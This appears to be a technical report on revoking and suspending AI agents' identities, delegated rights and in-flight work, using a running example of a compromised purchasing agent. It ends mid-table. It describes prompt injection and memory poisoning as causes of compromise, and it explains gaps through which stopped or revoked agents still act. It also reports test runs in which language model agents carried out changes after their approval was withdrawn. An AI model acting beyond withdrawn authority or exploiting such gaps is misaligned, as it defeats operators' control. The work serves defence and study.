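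The record works only if the registration service checks it before creating an identity. An audit log entry would help an investigator but would not stop the deployment tool at 10:30. Even that entry may be missing, since SPIFFE lists SPIRE's audit log as off by default.

Routine clean-up must not delete the record of a bar, and SPIRE's clean-up does keep bans. Lifting a bar should also be a separate operation from deleting an identity. In SPIRE, one operation does both. If they were separate, the colleague at 10:20 could delete a banned agent's leftovers without readmitting it. The conditions of return should specify who may lift a bar and on what evidence.

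Permanently barring an agent creates unnecessary work if the decision was wrong. Suppose the security team bars the purchasing agent because of an unexpected order for 400 laptops, then learns that a manager had approved it. The agent now needs a new identifier, and the supplier and every internal service must update their access lists. Suspending the agent during the investigation would have avoided this.

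### Holds, status lists and key states

Older standards for certificates and keys also distinguish temporary from permanent withdrawal. In X.509, the usual format for the certificates that machines use to identify themselves, an issuer withdraws a certificate by putting it on a revocation list, with an optional reason such as a compromised key. The withdrawal is final unless the reason is "certificate hold", which lets the issuer reinstate the certificate later.

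Someone who sees only that a certificate is revoked can't tell whether it may become valid again. The Online Certificate Status Protocol, which lets a verifier ask about one certificate at a time, returns "revoked" for both a temporary hold and a final revocation, and gives the reason separately, if at all. The distinction matters when an operator decides whether to keep the agent's private key, because the agent may need that key again after a hold. After a final revocation, the agent can get access only with a new certificate, and if its key was compromised, it needs a new key too.

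Two newer standards define status lists of the kind described earlier. In the World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List, each list has a stated purpose. An issuer can reverse an entry in a suspension list but must treat an entry in a revocation list as final. The Internet Engineering Task Force's Token Status List instead uses 0 for valid tokens, 1 for invalid tokens and 2 for suspended tokens. An issuer that uses only one bit per token to keep the list small can record only 0 or 1, so it cannot mark a token as suspended.

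In both formats, the issuer must never reverse a revocation, but nothing in the list prevents the issuer from changing a 1 back to a 0. A verifier that keeps only the newest edition would then accept the credential again, with no sign that the issuer had broken the rule.

Special Publication 800-57 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies a similar distinction to cryptographic keys. A key can be in one of six states: pre-activation, active, suspended, deactivated, compromised or destroyed. An organisation may suspend a key while it investigates a possible compromise and reactivate it if the suspicion proves unfounded, but it can't reactivate a key it has classed as compromised. It may keep some information about a key after destroying it, such as the key's identifier and the date of destruction.

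All these rules concern a certificate, token or key, and an agent's identity can outlast any of them. If a thief copies the purchasing agent's private key, the company should permanently revoke that key, but it can still issue the agent a new one under the same identity.

### States for the agent itself

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A registered agent has a record but may not yet have access, and a retired agent keeps its record after its access has ended for good.

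Their reasons for revocation are too varied for one state to cover all withdrawn agents. They include the end of a task, a cancelled workflow, the removal of a tool, a changed model or prompt, poisoned memory, a leaked credential, unusual calls and a detected injection. When the purchasing agent finishes matching invoices, its rights for that task should end, but nobody has reason to stop it from working tomorrow. If its memory contains a false note about a supplier, it should stay suspended at least until someone has dealt with the note.

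Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format in which agents and their supervisors report such conditions. The protocol records whether an agent is running separately from whether it is under restriction, so an agent can be online and quarantined at the same time. Version 0.1 is a working draft that no standards body has endorsed. It defines five governance states:

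- normal, with no restriction
- sandboxed, with reduced permissions
- quarantined, after anomalous behaviour such as a suspected prompt injection
- policy violation, after an attempt at a forbidden action
- under review, which suspends the agent until an operator decides

In the draft's example, a monitoring program detects that someone may have injected instructions into an agent that writes summaries, and puts the agent under review. A coordinating program compares the alert with other evidence, then quarantines the agent, sandboxes it or returns it to normal. The summary agent can't clear the restriction by reporting that it is healthy. None of the five states is permanent, so an operator who wants to ban an agent must record that decision elsewhere.

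The protocol reports a quarantine but relies on other components to enforce it. A program that assigns work can read the status and stop sending tasks to the purchasing agent. The supplier's portal, which doesn't read the status, would still accept the agent's fixed key. The draft lets the operator withdraw the credential a quarantined agent uses to send status reports, but that credential is separate from the tokens and keys the agent uses to place orders.

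Withdrawing that reporting credential could even cause the server to lose the quarantine. The server rejects the agent's reports, and after a period without valid reports it marks the agent as unreachable. If this continues for a set time (Gosmar and colleagues recommend 24 hours), the server may treat the agent as offline and discard its current state. The draft does not specify whether a quarantine survives this. The permanent history it recommends would still contain the quarantine, but a program that reads only current states might not find it. The company should therefore also store the restriction in the agent's identity record.

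A registry can also give an agent a status that looks permanent even when the reason for it is reversible. GoDaddy, a domain name registrar, runs an Agent Name Service in which agents have registered names and certificates. GoDaddy's *Revocation*, the reference for the service's revocation request, lists seven reasons taken from X.509, including key compromise, the end of operation, withdrawn privileges and certificate hold, which is reversible. Whichever reason the operator gives, the service sets the agent's status to "revoked", adds its certificate to a revocation list and flags its registry entry.

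The service has no separate status for an agent on hold. Another company that looked up the purchasing agent and saw "revoked" would also need the reason to know whether the operator meant a pause or a permanent removal. Even a reason that is reversible under X.509 doesn't mean that the registry will restore the agent. The service keeps the entry and can check it if the same agent applies again. It also returns a list of the internet address records that the agent's host is responsible for deleting.

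### When the cause determines whether return is possible

Under a fixed rule in the Cosmos blockchains, the reason a validator is removed determines whether it can return. A blockchain is a shared ledger, and its validators are the computers that check and sign each new block of entries. Each validator has a deposit at stake and can lose part of it for breaking the rules.

A validator that misses too many blocks loses a small part of its deposit and is suspended, or "jailed". Its operator can request its return after a minimum period, ten minutes by default in the software that these blockchains share. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same position in the ledger, it loses more of its deposit and the network permanently bars its signing key, which is known as "tombstoning".

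The difference reflects what each fault does to the ledger. A computer that was offline can resume work once its operator repairs it, and its absence created no false entries. Two conflicting signatures could lead participants to accept different versions of the ledger. They also suggest that the operator has lost control of the key or that two machines are using it.

This rule needs no investigation, because anyone can check the two signatures. It also ignores intent, so an operator who starts a backup machine with the same key while the main one is still running may sign twice by accident and receive the same permanent bar. The bar applies to the key, so the operator may be able to set up a new validator with another key.

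A company could apply similar rules to some agent failures. If the purchasing agent misses its health checks, the identity provider could suspend it and restore it once the checks succeed. If the agent's key signs requests on two machines at the same time, the provider could permanently ban that key. Prompt injection leaves no comparable proof, because a misled agent's order can look like any other. An automatic permanent ban for unusual orders would exclude many uncompromised agents, so suspension is the better immediate response to them.

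### The designs compared

The answers in the table apply only to the identity or credential that each design controls. An entry for a certificate, for example, does not mean that the agent cannot obtain another.

| Design and state | Does current access end? | Can the same identity or credential return? |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRE, evicted | The node agent must attest again; programs' certificates may last until expiry | Yes, by attestation, unless the method accepts the evidence only once |
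| SPIRE, banned | As for eviction | Only after DeleteAgent lifts the ban |
| SCIM deletion, as South recommends | Yes, at each application that carries it out | Yes, if someone can create the record again |
| X.509, certificate hold | Yes, once the verifier learns of it | Yes, if the issuer releases it |
| X.509, revoked for any other reason | Yes, once the verifier learns of it | No |
| W3C status list, suspended | Yes, once the verifier has the new list | Yes |
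| W3C status list, revoked | Yes, once the verifier has the new list | No |
| IETF status list, suspended | Yes, once the verifier has the new list | Yes |
| IETF status list, invalid | Yes, once the verifier has the new list | Not normally |
| NIST, suspended key | Yes, if its users follow the rule | Yes |
| NIST, compromised key | Yes for new uses; limited use with old data may continue | No |
| Surapani and colleagues, suspended | Yes, once the services enforce it | Yes |
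| Surapani and colleagues, retired | Yes, once the services enforce it | No |
| Gosmar and colleagues, quarantined | Only where other components act on the status | Yes |
| GoDaddy, revoked | Yes, once the verifier learns of it | Unclear for a hold; otherwise no for the certificate |
| Cosmos, jailed for downtime | Yes | Yes, after the minimum period |
| Cosmos, tombstoned for double-signing | Yes | No |
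| GDP Labs, suspended | No, tokens work until expiry | Yes |
| GDP Labs, revoked | No, tokens work until expiry | No |

Both questions have clear answers in Cosmos because all its validators apply the same rules to the same ledger. The purchasing agent deals with an issuer, several verifiers and an outside supplier, each with its own records, so no single operation settles both questions for the agent.

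## How far a revocation reaches through delegated rights

The operator of a compromised agent has to choose a revocation scope, meaning the set of credentials, agents, delegated rights and tasks that one decision covers. The attacker keeps some access if the scope is too narrow, and uncompromised agents stop working if it is too wide. The purchasing agent has passed some of its rights to two sub-agents, so the operator must also decide whether to revoke those rights along with the agent's own.

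### Levels of scope

The table lists the possible scopes from narrow to wide. It assumes the company runs three copies of the purchasing agent at headquarters and a similar agent in each branch office.

| Scope | What loses access in the example | Compromise that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The access token issued at 10:00 | Theft of that token and nothing else |
| One task | Everything the agent obtained or delegated to compare one set of quotations | A hostile quotation that only this task read |
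| One running instance | One of the three copies, on one machine | A compromised host, if each copy has its own key |
| One identity | All three copies | Theft of a private key that the copies share, or false notes in a memory store that they all read |
| A delegation tree | The agent, its two sub-agents and any agent they authorised | An agent that passed credentials or hostile instructions to its sub-agents |
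| A template or model version | The purchasing agents in every office that the company built from one template | A fault in the instructions, tools or model that they share |
| One operator | Every agent the company runs | A compromised issuer, or an incident whose extent nobody knows yet |

The size of the damage is a poor guide to how much to revoke. If a badly worded template causes one agent to order two years' supply of paper, the incident may look small, but every branch's agent may place the same order. A thief with a single access token may do far more harm, but revoking that token is enough to stop him.

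Some compromises don't match any level. If an accounting agent also reads the purchasing agent's memory store, the false notes in the store can mislead it too, even though it has a different identity, a different template and no delegated rights from the purchasing agent. The operator then needs a list of every agent that reads the store.

An operator can end a single task only if each token names the task it serves, and can cut off a single instance of an agent only if each instance has its own key. Otherwise, it has to revoke the agent's whole identity. If the cause of the compromise is still unknown, the operator can suspend agents widely and then restore them one group at a time as it finds evidence that they weren't compromised.

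### Propagation, dominance and resilience

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies the ways to withdraw a delegated right by three choices with two options each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. It bases the classification on existing database systems. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) turns the eight kinds into rules that a program can execute.

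Suppose the finance director owns the company's price database. She has given the head of purchasing and the head of IT the right to read it and to pass that right on. The head of purchasing has passed the right to the purchasing agent, and the agent has passed it to the sub-agent that compares quotations.

Propagation determines what happens to the sub-agent when the head of purchasing withdraws the agent's right. A local revocation affects only the purchasing agent. If the sub-agent would lose its right, the system reissues that right in the name of the head of purchasing. A global revocation also removes any rights that depended on the purchasing agent's right. Cramer and colleagues tie the choice to the reason for revoking. The people an employee authorised should keep their access if he moves to another job, but lose it if he has abused his rights. Similarly, a local revocation suits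 an agent that the company is replacing with a newer one, while a global revocation suits one that may have given its sub-agents hostile instructions.

Dominance concerns rights that the same agent received from other people. Suppose the head of purchasing also gave the right to her deputy, who granted it to the purchasing agent as well. With a weak revocation, she withdraws only her own grant, so the agent can still read the database through the deputy's. A strong revocation also removes the deputy's grant, because the deputy's right comes only from her. It would not remove a grant made by the head of IT, whose right comes directly from the finance director. The head of purchasing therefore can't be sure of stopping the agent by herself, but the finance director can, because every grant depends on her.

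Resilience determines whether a revocation survives later grants. If the head of purchasing deletes her grant at 10:10, anyone else with the right to pass on access can grant it to the agent again at 10:30. A resilient revocation instead records a denial, which overrides existing and new grants until someone removes it. The denial blocks a single right, much as SPIRE's ban blocks membership, and an operator can record it before the agent has received the right.

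A denial overrides earlier grants without deleting them, so they take effect again once someone lifts the denial. A denial can therefore serve as a suspension or a ban, depending on who may lift it and under what conditions.

How much a denial blocks depends on the rule for conflicts between denials and grants. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues describe several such rules in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*. If denials always take precedence, a denial from the head of purchasing blocks everyone's grants to the agent. If grants take precedence, her denial cancels only her own grant, and the head of IT can still let the agent in. If the newest entry takes precedence, a deployment script that renews the grant at 10:30 undoes the denial, so the denial is no longer resilient. Under another rule, people earlier in a chain of delegation overrule those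 later in it.

That last rule matches how companies usually work, but it is difficult to define safely. According to the same paper, the 2001 definitions could allow an agent access even though every chain between the owner and the agent included someone who had denied that agent access. Cramer's group corrected this and proved that deciding whether an agent has access under the new rule is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The problem becomes manageable if the company limits the length of delegation chains, or if its principals form a strict hierarchy with one superior each.

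If an attacker were influencing a purchasing agent, the finance director would want a strong, global denial, which would override the deputy's grant, end the sub-agent's derived right and block the 10:30 script. A weak, local deletion would be enough for an agent at the end of its useful life.

### A cascade that depends on time

A cascade is the spread of a revocation to the rights derived from the revoked right. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, developed an early rule for cascades for IBM's experimental database System R. In the example, A is the head of purchasing, B is the head of IT, P is the purchasing agent and S is the sub-agent. Each grant includes the right to pass the access on.

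| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | A grants P the right to read the price database |
| 20 | P grants S the same right |
| 30 | B grants P the same right |
| 40 | A revokes her grant to P |

At time 40, the system deletes A's grant and looks for the earliest grant that P still holds, which is B's at time 30. It then cancels every grant that P made before time 30. P keeps the right through B, but S loses it because P granted it to S at time 20. If S had passed the right to another agent, the system would repeat the check for S's grants.

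The rule follows from Griffiths and Wade's definition of revocation, which requires the records to look afterwards as if the revoked grant had never existed. Without A's grant, P would not have held the right at time 20 and could not have passed it to S. The system applies the rule to each permission separately, so S might lose the right to delete prices but keep the right to read them.

The result is different under a rule that ignores time, such as the weak global deletion that Cramer and colleagues define. This rule removes P's grants only if P loses its right to delegate. P still has that right through B, so S keeps its access.

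Both answers are defensible. S started work when P's only authority came from A. If A revoked because P had been misled, S could be carrying out a hostile instruction, and the older rule stops it. If A revoked only because her budget had run out, the older rule interrupts useful work for no benefit, though P can restore S's access at time 41 with a new grant under B's authority. Having to issue that grant is usually a smaller problem than letting a misled sub-agent continue. Zhu and Wang likewise note that the current state of the grants can be insufficient when the right result depends on their history.

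However, the older rule is not a dependable safeguard. If B had made his grant at time 15, S would have kept its access after A's revocation, whatever A's reason for revoking. Griffiths and Wade acknowledge that A can't predict what will happen to S, because she can't see P's other grants. To fix this, they propose labelled grants. If A labels her grant and P passes it on under the same label, A's revocation removes S's right even if B has also authorised P.

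Timestamps also stop colluding agents from keeping a revoked right by granting it to each other. Suppose B never made his grant, and S granted the right back to P at time 25. A system that checked only whether P still held a grant would find the one from S at time 40 and let both agents keep the right. Griffiths and Wade's rule cancels P's grant to S, because P made it before receiving the right back from S. S then no longer holds the right, so its grant to P is cancelled too. A system can reach the same result without timestamps by tracing every right back to the owner, since a loop between P and S never reaches her.

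### Two errors and an exact rule

A cascade can under-revoke, leaving derived rights in force after their only source is revoked, or over-revoke, cutting off agents that have independent authority. Suppose the purchasing agent and the accounting department have both authorised the sub-agent that matches invoices. If the company withdraws the purchasing agent's grant to the sub-agent and removes everything below that grant, the sub-agent's work for accounting stops too. If the purchasing agent has instead delegated to a supplier's agent, which delegated to a carrier's agent, a cascade that stops at the company's own records leaves the carrier's agent with access.

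Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a way to avoid both errors. They represent agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow from the agent that grants a right to the agent that receives it. Roots are the parties that verifiers trust from the start, such as the finance director. Let reach(*G*) be the set of all agents that some unbroken chain of valid delegations connects to a root in the graph *G*. If the company withdraws a delegation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are:

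*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

An agent belongs to this set only if every chain from a root to it used *e*. A program can find the set by searching the graph once before the withdrawal and once after. The invoice sub-agent stays active because accounting's chain remains, but the carrier's agent loses access because its only chain is gone. In the earlier cascade, VERA would leave both P and S active after A's revocation because it ignores the order of the grants.

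Removing a compromised agent usually means withdrawing all the grants it has received, and a system can get this wrong even if it handles each grant correctly. Suppose A and B revoke P at once. If only A's grant is removed, P and S still have authority through B, and if only B's is removed, they still have it through A. A system that calculates the effect of each withdrawal from the same old graph and combines the results will therefore revoke nobody. It should remove both grants before searching the graph, or update the graph after each withdrawal. In random graphs, calculating from the old graph missed at least one agent in an average of 21% of the sampled sets of withdrawals.

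To compare VERA with simpler rules, the researchers ran small workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times and recorded the delegations. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The researchers then simulated 1,960 withdrawals. Removing the whole subtree gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49.0%. In 320 cases chosen because an agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent every time and subtree removal never did.

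VERA was right in all 1,960 cases, but its own formula defined the right answer. The comparison is more useful for showing how often simple rules fail, though those failure rates depend on workflows that the researchers designed. They also examined 28 applications by other developers. Subtree removal was wrong for 54.9% of delegations in the 18 graphs from these applications that had no loops. Another 29 graphs had loops, which the method can't handle until someone separates each repetition into its own step.

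VERA also lets an outside verifier check the result without asking a central service. Whoever issues the revocation sends the verifier two lists, one of agents that keep their authority and one of agents that lose it. The verifier then makes three checks:

1. Each agent on the first list has a signed chain from a root that contains no revoked delegation.
2. Each agent on the second list comes with a signed and complete record of the delegations it has accepted, and any that remain valid come from other agents on the same list.
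3. The two lists do not overlap, and together they match a signed roster of every agent that had authority before.

The complete record in the second check prevents an issuer from hiding a valid delegation to make an active agent look cut off. In tests, the verifier rejected all 260 attempts to omit such information. The check took a median of 464 milliseconds for 2,000 agents, but the verifier needs to run it only when a revocation arrives, not at every call.

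The guarantee holds only if one valid chain is enough to authorise an agent, so the formula does not suit an order that needs approval from two managers. The organisations that run the agents must also not sign contradictory records, and someone must compile the roster. The verifier must have received the revocation, because VERA does not deliver it. The formula also does not recall work that an agent has already passed on.

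For compromised agents, a more important limit is that the graph shows who authorised each agent but not who influenced it. The invoice sub-agent keeps its authority through accounting even if the purchasing agent gave it a forged list of supplier bank accounts an hour earlier. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that removing everything held by one agent may be appropriate after a key compromise. An operator dealing with hostile instructions should use the graph to find which agents have lost authority, then separately suspend any agent that received data or instructions from the compromised one.

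### Tokens that agents narrow and pass on offline

Some tokens let an agent make a restricted copy without contacting the issuer. In a macaroon, a format that researchers introduced in 2014, the issuer calculates a signature from a secret key *k* and the token's identifier. The holder can add a condition, such as "price enquiries only", by using the current signature as the key for the next one:

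*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "price enquiries only")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "until 10:30")

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The purchasing agent gives its sub-agent the conditions and *s*₂ but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. The sub-agent can add conditions but can't remove any. A verifier that knows *k* repeats the calculation and accepts the token if the signatures match and the request meets every condition.

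The issuer may never learn that the copy exists, but it can still revoke all copies of the original by telling verifiers to reject the original identifier, which every copy contains. The verifier can cut off a single sub-agent only if something distinguishes that agent's copy, such as a condition with its own serial number. Otherwise the operator has to wait for the copy to expire. Liu, Yu and Jiang observe that macaroons depend on narrowing, short lifetimes or renewed contact, and that macaroons do not calculate which agents should lose authority when one delegation ends.

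A narrowed copy of a token behaves like one of Griffiths and Wade's labelled grants. Suppose the purchasing agent, P, holds one token from A and another from B, and makes S's copy from A's token. That copy stops working when the issuer withdraws A's token, and S can continue only if P gives it a new copy made from B's.

A runtime that creates every sub-agent itself can keep a full record of them. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes such a system, with a ledger that lists each agent, its parent and its grants. A new sub-agent's grant can't exceed its parent's. When an operator retires an agent, the system also retires everything below it, starting with the deepest. This order avoids leaving a sub-agent active after its parent has gone, provided that the parent can't create new ones in the meantime. Each agent in L3M has one parent, so removing the subtree can't take away authority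 that a sub-agent should keep from a second parent. However, the ledger covers only agents that the runtime manages, so a separate token issued to an outside service would have to be revoked separately.

### Shared credentials and other organisations

If several agents use the same key, revoking it stops all of them. Leaving it active to keep the healthy agents running also leaves whoever stole it with access. The logs don't help much, because the key shows only that one of its holders made a request. Separate keys take more work to manage, but they let an operator cut off one agent at a time.

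Revocation can reach too far when a single agent serves several people. Suppose two managers direct the purchasing agent in the same chat channel, and the company withdraws one manager's authority. The agent should stop acting for that manager but continue to serve the other. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a team. The company could approximate this by giving the agent a separate token for each manager and requiring it to use the right one for each request, but the agent could still use the wrong token if it misunderstands who made the request.

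When delegation crosses organisations, often nobody can see the whole delegation tree. The company knows that its agent authorised the supplier's agent, but only the supplier knows about the carrier. The issuer that revokes an OAuth token may have no record of tokens that another company issued later in the chain. South says OAuth works well within one trusted domain but less well across several, and finds that delegation chains lack clear ways to narrow rights at each step.

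In the LangGraph tests by Liu, Yu and Jiang, a cascade confined to one organisation failed in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation. VERA could calculate the right result in those cases because it had signed records from every organisation. In practice, a supplier may not want to share records that reveal its carriers. VERA's proofs reduce what each party must disclose by only about a third compared with sending the full graph.

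Without shared records, the company depends on its partners to pass the revocation on, and if a supplier fails to do so, the carrier's agent stays active. Short token lifetimes limit how long this can last without revealing the delegation tree. If the supplier's token lasts 15 minutes and the company requires every token derived from it to expire no later than it does, the carrier's access ends within 15 minutes of when the supplier's token was last renewed. The verifiers must enforce this limit, because a partner could otherwise issue a token that lasts longer.

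### All agents from one template

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an identity service for agents, can disable many related agents with one action. It creates each agent's identity from a reusable template called a blueprint. The agents have no credentials of their own, and the service uses the blueprint's credentials to request their tokens. As Datadog Security Labs explains, one registered application can therefore support many agent identities.

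If someone steals the credentials of the blueprint behind the purchasing agents, the operator should disable the blueprint and replace its credentials. Disabling only the headquarters agent is not enough, because the thief may still be able to request tokens for the branch agents. If a hostile quotation misled only the headquarters agent, the operator can disable that one identity and leave the branch agents running.

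Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* explains how to disable a single identity or a blueprint. Disabling a blueprint prevents its agents from authenticating but keeps their records, so an administrator can take this step during an investigation. Deleting the blueprint also deletes all its agents' identities and user accounts, which an administrator can restore within 30 days. After either action, tokens the agents already hold may still work until they expire.

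A blueprint can also serve several companies, each with its own separate area of the service, called a tenant. EntraDiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a newer option for such blueprints called "Disable in all tenants". This option would be useful if an agent that a vendor supplies to many customers had a fault, but it would also stop agents at companies that had seen no problem.

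Revoking a permission on a blueprint is less drastic than disabling all its agents. For example, administrators can stop all the purchasing agents from placing orders while letting them continue to compare prices. But they also need to check the permissions granted directly to each agent. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), an agent can inherit permissions from its blueprint or receive them directly, so removing the inherited permission may leave the direct one in force.

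The purchasing agents and a customer-service agent might have different blueprints but use the same language model. If that model proves unusually vulnerable to a certain injected instruction, disabling one blueprint leaves the other agents exposed. The operator needs a registry that records the exact model version behind each agent, so that it can suspend every identity that uses it. A label such as "latest" is not enough, because the provider can change the model behind it without any change to the company's records.

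For an incident that affects every agent, Microsoft describes a temporary hold on all agent authentication in a tenant. Administrators set it up through access policies and can reverse it later. Microsoft recommends first running the policies in report-only mode, which shows what they would block but delays the hold. A company that expects to need such a hold should run that test before an incident. It should also check that its investigation tools don't depend on the agents it would stop.

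## Stopping work already in progress

Revoking an agent's rights does not stop work the agent has already handed over. The operator has to stop that work at the services that will carry it out.

### Why an agent that looks stopped can still act

In Zhu and Wang's earlier example, a queued message could still turn a reservation into a completed action after the controller had revoked the token, received confirmation of the cancellation and seen the process exit.

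A service that checks a token when it accepts an order may not check it again before placing the order, so the order can go through even after every verifier has learned of the revocation. A service may likewise complete a prepared transaction, with only the final step left, without rechecking the token. A process exit doesn't show that such work has stopped, because it shows only that one program on one machine has ended.

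The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to each other, both treat cancellation as a request. A service can therefore acknowledge the request and still finish the job. Zhu and Wang consider this design reasonable because remote work may already have passed the point where anyone can stop it.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested how six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, handle a stop. In at least one set-up for each framework, an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In three, an action took effect after a reported timeout, and a fourth reported the timeout only once the action had finished. Five can pause a run until a person approves an action. In all five, another action in the same step took effect during the pause, so a later rejection could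 not prevent it.

Khan used small test programs without a language model, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. He also built a gate, outside the frameworks, that every action had to pass through. It blocked all the late actions he had measured, but it can't block an action that reaches a service by another route.

Services can have the same problem after a revocation. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) paused work that a service had already authorised, then revoked the authority or cleared the pending messages. He released the work once the service appeared to have finished.

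| System | Sign that the work had stopped | Late actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines | The permission was gone | 30 of 30 |
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | Every server in the test had applied the revocation | 10 of 10 |
| NATS, another messaging system | The server showed no stored or pending messages | 30 of 30 |

Santos-Grueiro staged these delays, so the counts do not estimate how often they occur in practice. After his repairs, none of the three systems had late actions. The Kubernetes repair checked the authority again just before saving the change. The Kafka and NATS repairs instead withheld the report of success until earlier work had finished. That work could still take effect, but only before the operator received the report.

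### Checking authority when an action takes effect

A service can prevent an agent's pending actions from taking effect after revocation by checking the agent's authority at the last point where it can still refuse. For an order, that point is just before the service commits the company to the purchase, which may be hours after the order entered the queue.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, compared this kind of check with a static one that did not account for later changes. Their scripted tests covered files, uploads, database queries and payments. In half of the tests, the agent's authority changed between planning an operation and executing it, for example because someone revoked it, it expired, or the service that confirms it became unreachable. The static check rejected none of the 112 outdated operations, while the repeated check rejected all of them. In a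 set of 16 cases where the authority was still valid, the repeated check allowed every operation.

In that paper, "recovery" means an agent's attempt to complete a task after a step has failed, not repairing a compromised agent or letting it return. The tests ran on local software, so they do not show how well the check would work across many companies' services.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires the check to find a single approval that is still in force, covers the exact action, and rests on facts that are still true. Suppose a manager approves an order for ten laptops at the March price. The price rises in April, and she approves the order again at the new price but then withdraws that second approval. If a service looks separately for an approval in force and an approval at the current price, the March approval will pass the first test and the withdrawn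 April approval will pass the second, so the service will place an order that nobody currently approves.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop by themselves when their authority changes. In each run, someone withdrew an approval or changed a fact it depended on. He ran each of five language models 36 times without notice of the change and 36 times with notice. The instructions told the agents to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many of each 36 runs ended in an unauthorised change for three of the models.

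| Model | Without notice of the change | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

In most of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the change before the notice could arrive. Services that checked the authority themselves allowed no unauthorised changes, but this was certain in advance because the researcher judged the results by the same rule the services applied. Notifying a capable agent is therefore useful, but the service still has to enforce the decision, particularly if the agent is compromised.

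The check is harder when one service holds the approval and another places the order, because the approval can change between the check and the order. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use permit for one exact action, and the order service uses up the permit in the same step that places the order.

Such a permit can remain valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn. If it lasts for a time *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the order service may accept it up to *τ* + 2*ε* after issue. With a 30-second permit and clocks accurate to one second, an order could go through 32 seconds after issue, even if the manager withdrew her approval after the first second. To stop the order sooner, the order service must be able to reject permits that have not yet expired.

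### Retiring an authority at every service

Each of these checks concerns one action. In a September 2026 paper, Zhu and Wang describe a protocol for ending all the work that depends on one authority, which they call the root. The protocol aims for root-scoped quiescence, a state in which the retired authority can cause no new action at any listed service and the operator has an account of the actions that got through during the shutdown. Work under other authorities can continue.

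The purchasing agent runs a nightly job at 02:00 to reorder low stock. The job runs under an authorisation from the head of purchasing, and a central ledger records the current version of that authorisation as epoch 7. For now, this example assumes that every order passes through the company's order service before it reaches a supplier. At 02:01:00, while the job is running, the security team decides to stop the agent.

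1. **Retire the epoch.** The ledger marks epoch 7 as retired and moves the authority to epoch 8. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already on their way. Epoch 8 grants nothing until someone issues a new authorisation under it.
2. **Stop new grants.** The issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any right under epoch 7. Work that already has its authorisation can still go ahead.
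3. **Install fences.** Each service records that it no longer accepts epoch 7. It checks that record whenever it is about to act, and the record survives a restart.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message on the list must reach one recorded outcome: a listed service accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it expires under a deadline that the system enforces.
5. **Rebind shared work.** If someone else has independently authorised a piece of work, the system can move it to that person's authority and let it continue.
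6. **Reach a verdict.** Each service sends a signed report, and a separate program decides whether the reports together prove that epoch 7 can cause nothing more.

In the example, the order service installs its fence at 02:01:10, ten seconds after the ledger retires the epoch.

| Work | Position at 02:01:00 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Paper order | The order service accepted it at 02:00:40 but has not sent it to the supplier | It goes ahead, with a receipt |
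| Toner order | On its way to the order service, where it arrives at 02:01:05 | The service accepts it because it has no fence yet, and issues a receipt |
| Pen order | In a queue; it reaches the order service at 02:01:20 | The fence rejects it |
| First-aid kits | A draft at the order service, which the safety officer has also authorised | The system rebinds it to her authority, and it goes ahead |
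| Tomorrow's run | The scheduler will start it at 02:00 | The scheduler's own fence stops it |

The toner order gets through because no system can install every fence at the instant the ledger changes. The protocol checks only whether the order service accepted the order before or after installing its own fence, and doesn't compare the clocks of different services. Once the fence is in place, the service signs a receipt that identifies the order, so nobody can use the toner order to justify a second one.

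If the company forgot to put a fence at the scheduler, tomorrow's run would start. The issuer would refuse it a new token under epoch 7, and the order service's fence would reject any order that relied on the old authority. But if the security team restored the agent under epoch 8, and the forgotten job could request a token under the new authorisation, the job would start ordering again. The scheduler therefore belongs on the list of services, even though it never places an order itself.

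The pen order shows why the protocol tracks messages separately. The queue may report that it is empty just after sending the message, and the order service may report that it has nothing pending just before the message arrives. Both reports are true even though the order is still on its way. Giving each message a unique identifier lets the protocol detect one that has been sent but not received. Comparing totals would be less reliable, since a duplicate of one message could offset the loss of another.

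Rebinding avoids the damage of a cascade that stops everything below the agent, but it works only if the safety officer's authorisation is current and sufficient by itself. If the first-aid order needed approval from both her and the head of purchasing, it would end with epoch 7. The system must also make a fresh authorisation decision and switch the order to her authority in a single step, without changing what the order says.

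Rebinding can preserve a harmful order because it leaves the contents unchanged. If a false note in the agent's memory raised the quantity from 5 first-aid kits to 500, the order will still be for 500 after it is rebound to the safety officer's authority. After a compromise, someone should check the contents of shared work before rebinding it.

### The three verdicts

The program that examines the reports returns one of three verdicts.

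| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
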